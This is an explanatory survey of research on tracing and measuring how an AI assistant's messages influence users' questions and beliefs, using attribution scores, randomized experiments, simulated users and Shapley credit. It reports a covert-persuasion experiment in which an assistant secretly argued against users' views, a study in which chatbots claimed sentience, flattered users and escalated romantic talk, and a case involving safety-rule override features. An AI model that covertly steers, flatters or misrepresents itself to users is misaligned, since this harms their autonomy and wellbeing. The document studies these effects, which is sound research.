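Part of that agreement comes from a rule that Tokengeist shares with the annotation instructions: every tool result depends only on the call that produced it. With averaged attention, adding this rule to a single pass accounts for 57% of the improvement in link score on ConFETTI and 34% on TauBench. Conversations in which people think through a question often involve no tools, and Tang and colleagues leave tests on ordinary dialogue to future work.

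### Why the trace stops at the user

Suppose someone runs Tokengeist on the tiredness conversation to find out why A3 recommends a TSH test. The strongest source is probably U3, where the user asks which thyroid test to request. Because U3 is a user message, that branch of the trace ends there and doesn't show that the assistant first brought up the thyroid in A1. Someone reading the graph could easily conclude that the idea came from the user.

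If A2 scored nearly as high as U3, the graph would also include a link from A3 to A2. But it would still have no link from U3 to A1 or A2, because Tokengeist treats everything the user writes as coming from outside the conversation.

Stopping the trace at user messages makes sense for the airline agent, since the customer's user ID and health reason come from outside, and a supervisor wants to know whether the agent's claims are based on them. But a study of the user's line of inquiry tries to explain the user messages themselves, so the trace would have to continue through U3 to A2 and A1, and then to U1.

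The software could do this with a small change, but it would need a way to score the user's text. Attribution normally uses the model that wrote the text, and no model wrote U3. Tang and colleagues faced a similar problem with TauBench, where the agent's messages came from GPT-4.1, whose internal workings aren't public. They calculated the scores by running smaller open models on the transcripts. When they used those models to trace text the models had written themselves, repetition also helped and the scoring methods ranked in the same order.

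That only partly supports using a reader model on human text. A user's message can be prompted by memories or worries from outside the conversation, and GPT-4.1 had none.

### Scoring the user's message with a reader model

A reader model is a language model that calculates the probability of text someone else wrote. The formula is the same as for removals, with the user's message as the target:

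score = log p(user message | full history) − log p(user message | history without the assistant's message)

The score is positive if the assistant's message made the user's message easier to predict, and negative if it made the user's message harder to predict, for example because the user ignored an offer and changed the subject.

In the tiredness conversation, both A1 and A2 mention the thyroid, so the researcher has to remove both to see their combined effect. Suppose the reader model gives the word "thyroid" in U3 a probability of 0.20 with the full history and 0.002 without those two messages. The word is 100 times more likely with the messages than without them, so the score is log(0.20) − log(0.002) = log(100), or about 4.6 nats.

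The score for the whole message is the sum of the scores for its parts, each calculated with the user's preceding words in place. These figures are also invented:

| Part of U3 | Probability with A1 and A2 | Probability without them | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My hands are often cold." | 0.0005 | 0.00002 | 3.2 |
| "thyroid" | 0.20 | 0.002 | 4.6 |
| "test" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

If the remaining words are equally likely either way, U3 scores 7.9 nats. The scores of its parts are more informative than the total. The sentence about cold hands accounts for 3.2 of those nats, although A2 can at most have prompted the user to mention them.

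Reader-model scores could detect some influence that other methods miss. In the invented writing session, "I can stop whenever I like, though" is a natural reply to the suggestion about phones, so a reader model would probably assign it a higher probability after that suggestion. It would probably also assign a higher probability to the real user's question about why an assistant always asked questions instead of giving solutions after the assistant's earlier messages.

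### What the score can and can't support

The 4.6 nats describe the reader model's predictions. They are at most evidence of dependence and don't show that the assistant caused the user to ask about the thyroid. A user who was going to ask about it anyway could have produced the same transcript, which would get the same score. Treating the 0.002 as the user's own chance of mentioning the thyroid without A1 and A2 would require evidence that the reader model imitates users well.

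Like other measures based on the user's text, the score also misses questions the user never asked.

Researchers must also decide what, if anything, should replace the messages they remove. If they delete A1 and A2, the "Yes, please" in U2 no longer answers anything, and a reader model may give odd probabilities for whatever follows. They could instead replace A1 with a similar list that omits the thyroid, and A2 with a list of the signs of low iron. Because those signs include cold hands, the score for "My hands are often cold" would probably fall, while the score for "thyroid" would stay high. Neither set of scores is wrong, because they compare the assistant's messages with different alternatives.

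One could test the method on the essays from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, in which the assistant's randomly assigned stance changed which topics people wrote about. If reader-model scores measure influence, they should be highest for text on the topics where the positive and critical groups differed most. If they are just as high for topics that both groups would have covered anyway, they mainly measure relatedness.

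An older study, *Attribution and Alignment* (Molnar, Jumelet and colleagues, 2023), used a similar approach on conversations between people. The researchers took ten-utterance extracts from telephone calls and from a task in which one person guides another along a route on a map. They had GPT-2, OPT and DialoGPT process the last utterance and calculated how much each of the previous nine contributed to the prediction. They used DeepLift, which traces contributions back through the network, instead of removing text.

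After training on the telephone calls, the models relied more on recent utterances, especially the other speaker's, but there was no clear trend for the map task. For GPT-2 on the telephone calls, earlier utterances scored higher if they shared phrases with the last one, but lower if they shared individual words. Attribution scores therefore may not simply reflect what a speaker picked up from their partner. Because Molnar and colleagues rescaled the scores within each extract, the scores show which utterances mattered most to the model's prediction, but not whether any mattered much.

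### Finding what it was about a message

A high score for A2 doesn't show which property of the message mattered. It could be the list of symptoms, the confident tone or the focus on a single explanation. Sparse autoencoders can help identify the property from the reader model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of these features respond to something recognizable, such as neuroscience or the use of similes.

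Standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce a separate set of features for every token, which becomes unmanageable in a long conversation. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) instead average the activations across each turn (one message) and represent the average with about 128 features from a set of 32,768. Details of individual words tend to cancel out, while the topic and tone remain.

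For example, a model wrote that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the correct answer is 88. The averaged features included one for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, while the token-level features only picked up digits and numerical reasoning.

Averaging features loses detail. Another model, asked to pick the right message out of ten using only its features, succeeded 73.9% of the time with averaged features and 95.0% with the best token-level ones. But averaged features were judged to describe a message more completely in 87.9% of comparisons. They would therefore be a poor way to trace the word "thyroid" and a better way to study how A2 framed the user's symptoms.

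Der and colleagues build a graph in which each node is a feature in a particular message and each link is an estimate of how much one feature affects another. They estimate that a ten-message conversation of 250 tokens would produce about 5,000 nodes, compared with 128,000 for token-level features. They applied this method to a 14-message conversation in which a model first refused a request, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The graph linked the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and linked that feature to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier messages.

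This explanation is plausible, but the researchers assembled it by hand from about 1,300 nodes that remained after automatic pruning, and it covers only one conversation. For a more systematic test of the links, they took 300 conversations of two, four or six messages, strengthened a feature in one message and measured the change in a later feature. The links predicted the direction of the change almost every time. They predicted its size less accurately, and that accuracy fell as conversations got longer, so the sizes of the links in a 14-message graph deserve some caution.

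Another test suggests the method may not separate influences very sharply. Der and colleagues wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions, then asked eight questions that each called for a particular paragraph. Compared with a neutral question, each one raised the share of influence attributed to the relevant paragraph, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. When a user wrote that they felt hopeless, for example, the share for the crisis hotline paragraph rose from 6.2% to 7.2%.

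Researchers could build the same graphs with a user's message as the target. For U3, the graph might show that the reader model's prediction of "thyroid" depended more on a feature for medical diagnosis in A2 than on a feature for A2's confident tone. Der and colleagues trained their features on messages from both users and assistants after finding that features trained only on assistant messages represented user messages 1.5 to 3 times less accurately.

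## Estimating what the user would have asked or believed otherwise

A reader model can calculate how likely a user's message was with and without an earlier message from the assistant, but both probabilities are only the model's estimates. To measure the effect on the actual person, researchers have to estimate what that person would have asked or believed without the assistant's message, which nobody can observe. They can do this for groups of people by randomizing what the assistant writes, or replace the person with a simulated user, which costs less but is harder to trust.

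### Two possible next messages

The effect of sending message a instead of message b is the difference between what the same user would do after each. In the middle of a conversation, what the user does also depends on everything written so far, h:

effect = Y(h, a) − Y(h, b)

Y is the outcome the researcher wants to explain. If Y is 1 when the user's next message asks about the thyroid and 0 when it doesn't, the effect is 1 for someone the earlier message prompted to ask, 0 for someone it made no difference to, and −1 for someone it discouraged from asking. Statisticians call the values of Y with and without the earlier message potential outcomes.

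The average effect over many users is easier to estimate because it equals the average of Y(h, a) minus the average of Y(h, b), and the two averages can come from different groups of people. The groups must be alike in every way that affects Y, and random assignment makes them so, apart from chance differences.

### Randomizing assistants and randomizing messages

*What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) works out what researchers can learn by randomizing different parts of a conversation. Most experiments randomize the whole assistant, usually by changing its instructions. This identifies the effect of deploying one assistant instead of another, including everything that happens in the resulting conversations.

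Assigning people to different chatbots doesn't identify the effect of having a particular kind of conversation. Fresh and Shin imagine a study of whether incivility changes people's views of democracy, in which a rude chatbot talks to a therapist and to an internet troll. The therapist calms the conversation down, while the troll trades insults with the chatbot. Comparing everyone assigned to the rude chatbot with everyone assigned to a polite one is fair because both groups contain therapists and trolls, but comparing people whose conversations turned nasty with those whose conversations stayed civil largely compares trolls with therapists.

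To study a single message, researchers can randomize at that point in the conversation. In the tiredness example, when someone asks why they are tired, the software could choose at random between A1 and the same list without the thyroid offer. Because the choice doesn't depend on the user, the two groups should be alike, even in worries they never typed.

Without this step, researchers have to assume that users who received different messages were otherwise comparable, given the conversation so far. Fresh and Shin doubt that this usually holds, because users' hidden traits shape the conversation, which then shapes the next message. That seems too pessimistic for an AI assistant, because a user's hidden worry can affect the reply only through what the user typed, which is in the log. (A stored memory or user profile would have to be in the log too.) In practice, the more serious problem is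 that almost no two conversations contain the same text, so a researcher will rarely find two users with the same history and different replies. A developer can get around this by generating two replies to the same history and sending one at random.

Randomizing a message doesn't show which of its properties mattered. With the offer, A1 is also longer and ends by inviting a reply. The effect may also depend on the earlier conversation. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot that writes "I understand your concern about democratic institutions", which could seem sincere after a respectful exchange and sarcastic after a dismissive one. Averaging over both conversations would hide the difference.

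### How many users asked because of the offer?

Suppose 2,000 people ask why they are tired. The software randomly gives 1,000 of them A1 with the thyroid offer and the other 1,000 the same list without it. Counting anyone who says yes to the offer, 600 people (60%) in the first group ask about the thyroid, compared with 150 (15%) in the second. The average effect of the offer is 45 percentage points.

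This doesn't show what share of the 600 asked because of the offer. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this share the probability of necessity: the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both happened. No experiment can measure it directly, but the two percentages put limits on it.

Because the groups are alike, about 150 of the 1,000 people who got the offer would have asked without it. If all 150 are among the 600 who asked, the other 450 asked only because of the offer, which is 75% of the 600. If some of the 150 are instead among the 400 who didn't ask, perhaps because the offer annoyed them, the share is higher. The two extremes look like this:

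| Out of 1,000 people who got the offer | Offer puts nobody off | Offer puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Would ask either way | 150 | 0 |
| Ask only with the offer | 450 | 600 |
| Would ask only without the offer | 0 | 150 |
| Would never ask | 400 | 250 |
| Share of askers who needed the offer | 75% | 100% |

So at least 75% of the people who got the offer and asked would not have asked without it. The general formula for the lower limit is:

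probability of necessity ≥ 1 − 1/RR

RR is the relative risk, the rate with the cause divided by the rate without it. Here it is 0.60/0.15 = 4, which gives 1 − 1/4 = 75%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible for a harm. By this formula, a relative risk above 2 means the harm more likely than not wouldn't have happened without the cause.

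The lower limit depends on several assumptions:

- Assignment was random, or as good as random.
- One user's message didn't affect another user's question, for example through a memory that the assistant shares between users.
- Everyone in a group got the same treatment, so "with the offer" has one meaning.
- The percentages are accurate. With 100 people in each group instead of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the lower limit would run from about 59% to 85%.

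To put the figure at exactly 75%, a researcher must also assume that the offer never stops anyone from asking. That assumption is probably close to true for a polite offer, but less so for a pushy one.

The 75% also describes the group and may not fit any particular member of it. Suppose half the users have a relative with a thyroid condition, and those users are much more likely to think of the thyroid by themselves:

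| | Ask with the offer | Ask without it | Share of askers who needed the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative with a thyroid condition | 90% | 30% | 67–78% |
| No such relative | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Everyone | 60% | 15% | 75–83% |

The overall percentages are the same as before, but the upper limit has dropped from 100% to 83%. At least 20% of users with an affected relative must be people who would ask either way, since 90% and 30% add up to 120%. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) discusses when splitting people into groups like this narrows the limits. It cites a breast-cancer study of 192 patients in which the upper limit on a related probability fell from 0.237 to 0.168. The split has to use traits that the message couldn't have changed, such as family history, rather than how worried users were after reading A1.

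Ordinary chat logs can be badly misleading. Suppose the 60% and 15% came from logs in which the assistant made the offer to half its users, mostly those who had mentioned feeling cold. A researcher then withholds the offer from a random sample of users, and 30% of them ask about the thyroid anyway. In the logs, only 15% of the half without the offer asked. The other half must therefore have had a 45% chance of asking without it, since the two halves average 30%. Tian and Pearl's formulas for combining logs with experiments then give a lower limit of (60 − 45)/60, or 25%, and an upper limit of 92%. With a range that wide, the researcher would know little about any one user.

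### Experiments with suggested questions

In *What's The Latest?*, Laban, Canny and Hearst (2021) ran a small trial that resembles the thyroid example. They randomly assigned 56 people to use one of three versions of a news chatbot to read the news for eight minutes. One version suggested questions that an algorithm had picked as informative, one suggested questions chosen at random from those the algorithm had passed over, and one suggested no questions.

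| Average per person | No suggestions | Random suggestions | Informative suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on suggestions | | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Questions the person wrote | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Total | 2.2 | 9.3 | 13.4 |

People asked four to six times as many questions when they could click on suggestions. Even suggestions that the algorithm had not selected got 8.2 clicks, so much of the uptake probably came from convenience. The average wait for an answer was also shorter with suggestions (about 1.8 seconds, compared with 4.5 without), because the chatbot had prepared the suggested questions' answers in advance. This may account for some of the increase in questions.

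People with suggestions asked 32% to 50% fewer questions of their own (second row). Because these differences weren't statistically significant, Laban and colleagues conclude that suggestions didn't prevent people from asking their own questions, but a trial this small can't rule out a real drop of that size. The chatbot was also far more limited than current assistants. It answered with passages from news articles, and users complained that these often didn't answer their questions.

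More recent studies use better assistants but don't isolate the effect of a suggestion on the user's next question. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared a health assistant that asked users about their situation with a baseline assistant. Users of the assistant that asked questions more often replied with details, such as the kind of exercise they enjoyed. Baseline users were more likely to volunteer something the assistant hadn't asked about, change the subject or leave early. One switched from asking about a vaccine to asking whether type 2 diabetes is reversible. This is good evidence that conversations take a different course when an assistant asks questions, but the study compared whole assistants, so it can't show the effect of any one question.

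In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), people compared three replies to the same user message: a direct answer, an ordinary follow-up question and a follow-up question designed to express curiosity. This comes closer to isolating the effect of the question. However, participants said which reply would make them more likely to continue, which may not match what they would do. The study also didn't record what they would have asked next. A developer could find out by showing an offer to a random half of users and logging everyone's next message.

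### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomized whole assistants for much longer. They built their own chatbot, gave registered voters in three US states four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

- Covert: for eight weeks, the assistant argued against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did this only when the topic came up naturally, and at most once in a relevant conversation.
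- Open: the assistant behaved normally for eight weeks. In the final survey, the person then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.
- Control: the assistant behaved normally, and the final survey included a chat about autumn.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. Covert persuasion moved the vote by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

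The 1-point effect is an estimate of what would happen if a company quietly changed its assistant's instructions and people then used the assistant as they liked, while the 21-point effect is an estimate of what happens when people have a persuasive conversation because a survey tells them to.

Much of the gap comes from how rarely the covert assistant had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of its users. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest, along with suggested conversation topics about money and the economy, and the share rose to 60%. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users might give an assistant even fewer chances.

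To estimate the effect on people who actually encountered the arguments, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in exposure. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never had such a conversation. The result is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The mentions were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Having more persuasive conversations didn't seem to increase the effect either. The third of users the researchers expected to give the assistant the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third averaged 0.78, but their views moved by similar amounts.

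The timing of the measurements favours the open conversation, because people gave their views immediately afterwards, while many people in the covert group had last encountered an argument days or weeks earlier. A side experiment suggests how much this matters. In the third week, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The effect fell by 40%, from 0.168 standard deviations at first to 0.101 three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation fell by the same proportion, it would still be about three times the estimate for people who encountered the covert arguments.

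The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a few passing arguments shift opinions much less than one sustained conversation does. It is weaker evidence about steering in general, because the assistant's instructions were restrained, basic income is only one topic, and the outcome was an opinion that users already held. People may be easier to influence when they have no opinion yet, as with the possible causes of tiredness.

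### Simulated users

An experiment like this takes months and can test only a few alternatives. With a simulated user, a researcher can give a model the conversation up to A1, have it write the next user message 1,000 times, then remove the offer and repeat. If 60% of the messages in the first set are questions about the thyroid, compared with 15% in the second, the simulated effect is 45 percentage points. Whether real users would show the same effect depends on whether the model responds to removing the offer as they would.

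Moore and colleagues built a simulated user to go with PersuasionTrace, the platform they used to collect belief ratings after each message. It has a Bayesian network, a set of beliefs with probabilities and links that specify how a change in one belief affects the others. For example, someone who becomes more convinced that short videos reduce attention spans should also become more inclined to think that social media makes people stupid. The researchers built networks for 27 debate topics, with an average of about three and a half supporting beliefs each. After each message from the persuader, the simulated user goes through three steps:

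1. Split the message into claims. A language model labels each claim with the beliefs it bears on, the direction it pushes them in, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. Update the beliefs. Each claim raises or lowers the relevant probabilities slightly. The size of the push depends on how relevant the claim is and on the simulated person's character, since some respond to logic and others to emotion or authority.
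3. Write a reply. A language model gets the new probabilities, the claims and the conversation so far, and writes what the user says next.

In the tiredness conversation, step 1 might extract from A2 the claim that an underactive thyroid causes cold hands. Step 2 would raise the probability that the user's cold hands are a symptom, and with it the probability that the thyroid is the cause. Step 3 could then produce something like U3.

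To test how human the simulated user seemed, Moore and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read conversations together with the belief ratings and score the user's side from 0 to 100. They scored 50 conversations from each source:

| Who played the user | Average score |
|---|---|
| Simulated user with the Bayesian network | 81.3 |
| Real people | 80.0 |
| Plain language model | 64.7 |
| Language model with the network described in its prompt | 64.2 |

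The last row suggests that giving a model the connections between beliefs isn't enough, and that the separate update step matters. But the scores reflect only GPT-5.4's judgments of what seems human. A smaller version of the same model wrote the simulated user's replies, so the two may have learned similar patterns of how people talk. A simulated user could also write convincing messages and still react differently than a real user would when the assistant's message changes.

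A comparison with real people's final beliefs gave much less clear results. The researchers started each simulated user with roughly the same beliefs as a real person and measured how far its final beliefs and belief changes were from that person's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.1429 with the Bayesian network and 0.1454 with the plain model, a difference of 0.0025. Moore and colleagues call this only a "pilot signal", and it covers a single debate topic. Predicting each person's results from those of another real person with similar starting beliefs gave a larger error, 0.1507. This doesn't show that the simulations are more humanlike than real people. A program that always predicted the average outcome would probably also beat a randomly chosen person, because averaging removes the individual quirks that add to the error.

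Another test changed the persuader's messages, which is closer to what a counterfactual requires. A "naive" persuader replaced GPT-5's arguments with repeated assertions that the statement was true or that it was false. The plain model's beliefs changed more after repetition than after arguments. In one case about internet censorship, its belief rose from 0.027 to 0.030 after GPT-5's arguments, but to 0.92 after repetition. The beliefs of the user with the Bayesian network changed less after repetition. That is more plausible, but no real people took part in this test, so nobody knows how much repetition would have changed their beliefs.

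The choice of simulated user also changed which persuader ranked best. Moore and colleagues compared the naive persuader with five leading models. It came second when the plain model simulated the user, first when the model with the network in its prompt did, and last when the full Bayesian network did. A researcher who relied on either of the first two simulated users would conclude that repeating a claim works better than most arguments.

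### Can models write what users would write?

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, gave 11 open-weight models a question and an answer and had them write the user's next message. Another model judged whether each message was a genuine follow-up that responded to the conversation. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they almost never wrote genuine follow-ups to school mathematics problems. Qwen3.5-27B, for instance, did so 0% of the time and often repeated the original question. With more randomness in its choice of words, it wrote genuine follow-ups 22% of the time. Larger models solved more of the problems but weren't reliably better at writing follow-ups.

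Shekkizhar and colleagues say they weren't testing user simulation. They didn't instruct the models to play a person, and the tasks gave a user little reason to continue, since someone who gets the correct answer to a sum may have nothing to add. The results are a reason not to assume that a capable assistant can also predict users, but a model with proper instructions or training might predict them much better.

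*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested models that did have instructions. The models played customers talking to a customer-service assistant, and the researchers measured how many of these simulated customers gave their contact details. In the real conversations, 51.24% of customers did. Among general-purpose models, the rate ranged from 5.8% to 79.7%, so some were much too reluctant and others much too willing. Every model designed for role-play was too reluctant, with rates from 9.9% to 26.2%.

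The researchers then trained their own simulated customer on 8,040 real conversations, rewarding it when its interest rose and fell as a real customer's did. It matched individual outcomes better than the other models, and people trying to tell its conversations from real ones did little better than guessing. Training on real behaviour seems to help a lot. However, in the main tests the simulated customer talked to the assistant that the company already used. Those results don't show how it would respond to an assistant that behaved differently, which we would need to know to estimate influence.

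### Labels that give away the ending

Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, show how a simulated user can fail this test even if its writing is perfect. To simulate a particular kind of user, such as one who is easily frustrated, developers often have a model label the users in finished conversations, then train the simulated user to act according to its label. But the old assistant may have caused the frustration by giving poor answers. In that case, the simulated user will act frustrated even when a new assistant answers well.

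In the thyroid example, suppose every conversation in the logs contains the offer and 60% of users ask about the thyroid, but only 15% would have asked without the offer. The labelling model tags the 60% who asked as "interested in the thyroid". A researcher trains a simulated user on these labels, removes the offer, and runs the simulation with the same mix of labels. About 60% of the simulated users still ask about the thyroid, because the simulated user was trained to ask about it when given that label. The researcher would conclude that the offer has almost no effect, when it actually raises the share of users who ask by 45 percentage points.

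Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this bias arises whenever a label depends on what the assistant did. They also show that the mismatch between simulated and real users can grow rapidly with each exchange if the new assistant differs from the old one. They propose three remedies:

- Use only facts that were true before the conversation, such as the user's age or original goal.
- Update the user's state as the conversation goes on, using only what has happened so far.
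- Tell the simulated user how the new assistant behaves, so that it doesn't assume the old one's behaviour.

The first two make the simulation less convenient. A developer who wants to see how an assistant handles frustration can no longer specify a frustrated user, only an impatient one who may or may not become frustrated. TRACER may have a mild form of the problem, because the model that scored customers' interest at each step was given the whole conversation. In the thyroid example, if every user in the logs got the offer, the simulated user's behavior without it would be a guess, whatever labels were used.

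### Rerunning the assistant

Replay experiments change what the user wrote and observe how the assistant responds, which avoids the need for simulated people. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) took messages that people had sent while solving puzzles in the board game Othello with an assistant's help. A language model changed one aspect of each message. For example, it changed "What would you recommend now?" to "How did b7 turn out?", which asks about the previous move. The researchers then ran the assistant on both versions, with the same board and earlier messages.

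| Change to the user's message | Assistant's response | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| From asking about the next move to asking about the last one | Describes the board | 16% | 94% |
| From asking whether a move is good to asking for the best move | Names the best move | 46% | 94% |
| From asking for the best move to asking whether a move is good | Names the best move | 94% | 74% |

For the first two changes, the effects went in the same direction with all four assistant models the researchers tried. Only the wording changed, so this is strong evidence that the user's wording caused the difference in the replies. Li and colleagues limit their claim to this effect on the replies. They also found that people who thought aloud more during the assisted puzzle did better on later puzzles without help, but the replays can't show whether thinking aloud was the reason.

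The researchers first tried simulating whole players, which worked less well than replays. The odds that the assistant would simply name the best move fell by more than half when real players thought aloud, but roughly doubled when simulated players did, perhaps because simulated players mentioned specific squares more often.

Replays can also show how the earlier conversation affects an answer. In *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), a model answered the same final user message after the full conversation, after a short reconstruction of it, or with no earlier conversation. Velez and colleagues used replays to plan their experiment. They reran participants' earlier conversations with the persuasive instructions to see how often the assistant would have brought up basic income, and used the results to predict which participants would give it the most opportunities to do so.

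All these studies depend on resetting the assistant to exactly the same earlier state, which isn't possible with a person. If a user saw A1 one day and the version without the offer the next, we would learn only what they ask after reading both.

A researcher can still use replays to find out what the assistant would have written without an instruction to make offers, which provides a realistic message b. But to estimate what users would have done after reading message b, the researcher has to send it to randomly selected people who haven't seen message a.

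## Why influence in a conversation cannot be divided cleanly among messages

Randomizing a message shows how much difference it made at that point in the conversation. But when a researcher does this for every message, the effects often don't add up to the total influence on the user's request, however much data the researcher has. In those cases, the results can't be reported as shares, with so much of the request due to A1 and so much due to A2.

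### Messages that work together

Suppose researchers experiment with the tiredness conversation, in which A1 offers to go through the signs of an underactive thyroid and A2 lists them. They find these (invented) chances that the user requests a thyroid test:

| Messages sent | Chance of a request |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| A1 only | 15% |
| A2 only | 25% |
| Both | 65% |

Together, the messages raise the chance by 60 percentage points. Leave-one-out credit gives each message the amount by which the chance falls when that message alone is removed. Without A1 the chance falls from 65% to 25%, so A1 gets 40 points. Without A2 it falls to 15%, so A2 gets 50 points, and the two credits add up to 90 points instead of 60.

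Adding each message on its own assigns too little credit. A1 gets 10 points (15 − 5) and A2 gets 20 (25 − 5), which together explain only half the rise. The other 30 points appear only when the user gets both messages, perhaps because a list of signs is more persuasive to someone who already suspects their thyroid. Leave-one-out credit counts those 30 points twice, once for each message.

Shapley values average what each message adds over every order in which the messages could arrive:

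| Order | A1 adds | A2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| A1, then A2 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 65 − 15 = 50 |
| A2, then A1 | 65 − 25 = 40 | 25 − 5 = 20 |
| Average | 25 | 35 |

Each message now gets credit for the effect it has alone plus half of the 30 joint points, so the credits add up to 60. The equal split comes from the method's rules, not from any evidence in the experiment.

A belief trace has a similar problem. If A1 made the user more receptive to A2, that effect is part of the 35 points recorded after A2. This is easier to miss because the user's changes of +10, +35 and −15 add up exactly to the total, so they look like each message's share of the influence.

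### Messages that depend on earlier ones

The 25% for A2 alone is hard to interpret. A2 lists the signs of an underactive thyroid, which the user requested only because of the offer in A1. Without A1, the assistant would probably not have listed them. To measure the 25%, researchers would have to make the assistant volunteer the list when the user asks, "Why am I so tired lately?" That conversation differs from the one they want to explain, yet both the leave-one-out and the Shapley credits depend on that figure.

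*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) addresses this by using only the orders that fit the known causal order. A1 has to come first, so A1 gets 10 points and A2 gets 50. The 25% is no longer needed, but A1 now looks minor even though no user would have received A2 without A1.

This result depends on what "A1 only" means. The 15% assumes that the researchers block A2, for example by having the assistant reply to the user's request with something else. Suppose they let the conversation continue as usual instead, and 80% of users accept the offer and receive A2. If these users are otherwise like the rest, the chance of a request after A1 is:

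0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 15% = 55%

A1 now gets 50 points (55 − 5) and A2 gets 10 (65 − 55), which reverses the earlier result. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) applies asymmetric Shapley values to genetic data. It describes a version of this second approach that fills in the later factors with the values they usually take given the earlier ones.

It would be misleading to pick one of these splits and call it the true one.

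Researchers can instead report the effect of each decision the assistant's developer could change. Making the offer raised the chance of a request from 5% to 55%. Once a user had accepted, listing the signs rather than giving another reply raised that chance from 15% to 65%. Random assignment can establish both figures, but the effects overlap, so adding them would count some of the influence twice.

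### Credit scores for AI agents

Developers who train AI agents face the same problem, because a score for a whole dialogue doesn't show which messages were responsible for it. In *SAVOIR*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated Shapley values for a model's messages in role-played negotiations and other social situations. For each combination of messages, they rebuilt the dialogue with only those messages and the partner's replies to them. They then had models continue it twice and score the results.

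In one example, Mia wants to finish a video game and Benjamin wants help with a speech. The dialogue scores 5.0 with none of Mia's four messages and 8.0 with all of them. Adding only her most specific offer, to finish in five minutes and write a detailed outline, raises the score by 2.5. Removing that offer from the full dialogue lowers the score by only 1.2, probably because another message already promises help. The offer's Shapley value is 1.5. These messages partly substitute for each other, unlike A1 and A2, which reinforce each other.

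With two messages, a message's Shapley value is the average of the effect of adding it alone and the effect of removing it from the pair. *CASI* (2026), a paper on search agents, proves that those two tests aren't generally enough for longer sequences, because the combinations in between also matter. Ten messages have 1,024 combinations. Feng and colleagues limited the computation by sampling at most 200 combinations per dialogue.

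*LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) applies leave-one-out credit to agents that search up to three times before answering a question. Zhu and colleagues replaced one search and its results (which they call a "turn") with a deletion marker, then measured how much the model's log-probability for the correct answer fell. The later searches stayed in place, even if the agent had written them in response to the deleted one. This is like deleting A1 but keeping the user's "Yes, please". They acknowledge that their score isn't an identified causal effect and doesn't model interactions between searches.

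Such scores can still be useful for training. Agents trained with LOTAPO gave exactly the right answer 32.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the best competing method. But both papers score the behaviour of models. In Feng and colleagues' dialogues, the partner and the judge are both models. To get equivalent scores for human beliefs, researchers would need a separate group of people for each combination of messages, because they can't undo the effect of one combination on a person before testing the next.

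### When the user shapes the answer

Even if influence could be divided perfectly among the assistant's messages, the division would leave out the user's part in producing them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who had a chatbot write a ritual message to preserve the chatbot's personality. The user pasted the message into several conversations and kept revising it, and the chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". Each version came out of one exchange and influenced the next.

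The study covers 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families reported it. Some responded to a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization. Their logs contain 391,562 messages, nearly half of them from two people. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

A team that included a psychiatrist read samples of the logs and developed 28 codes, such as a user endorsing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted. The researchers checked 560 of these labels by hand, and the model agreed moderately with the human majority (a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.61 among the humans). In the half of the labels chosen at random, the model applied a code 49 times and the human majority 25 times, so the percentages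 below may be too high.

Several patterns recurred:

- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel.
- Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%.
- When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to do so within the next three messages (7.4 times, by the study's estimate).
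- After a message expressing romantic interest, conversations went on for more than twice as long as after other messages.

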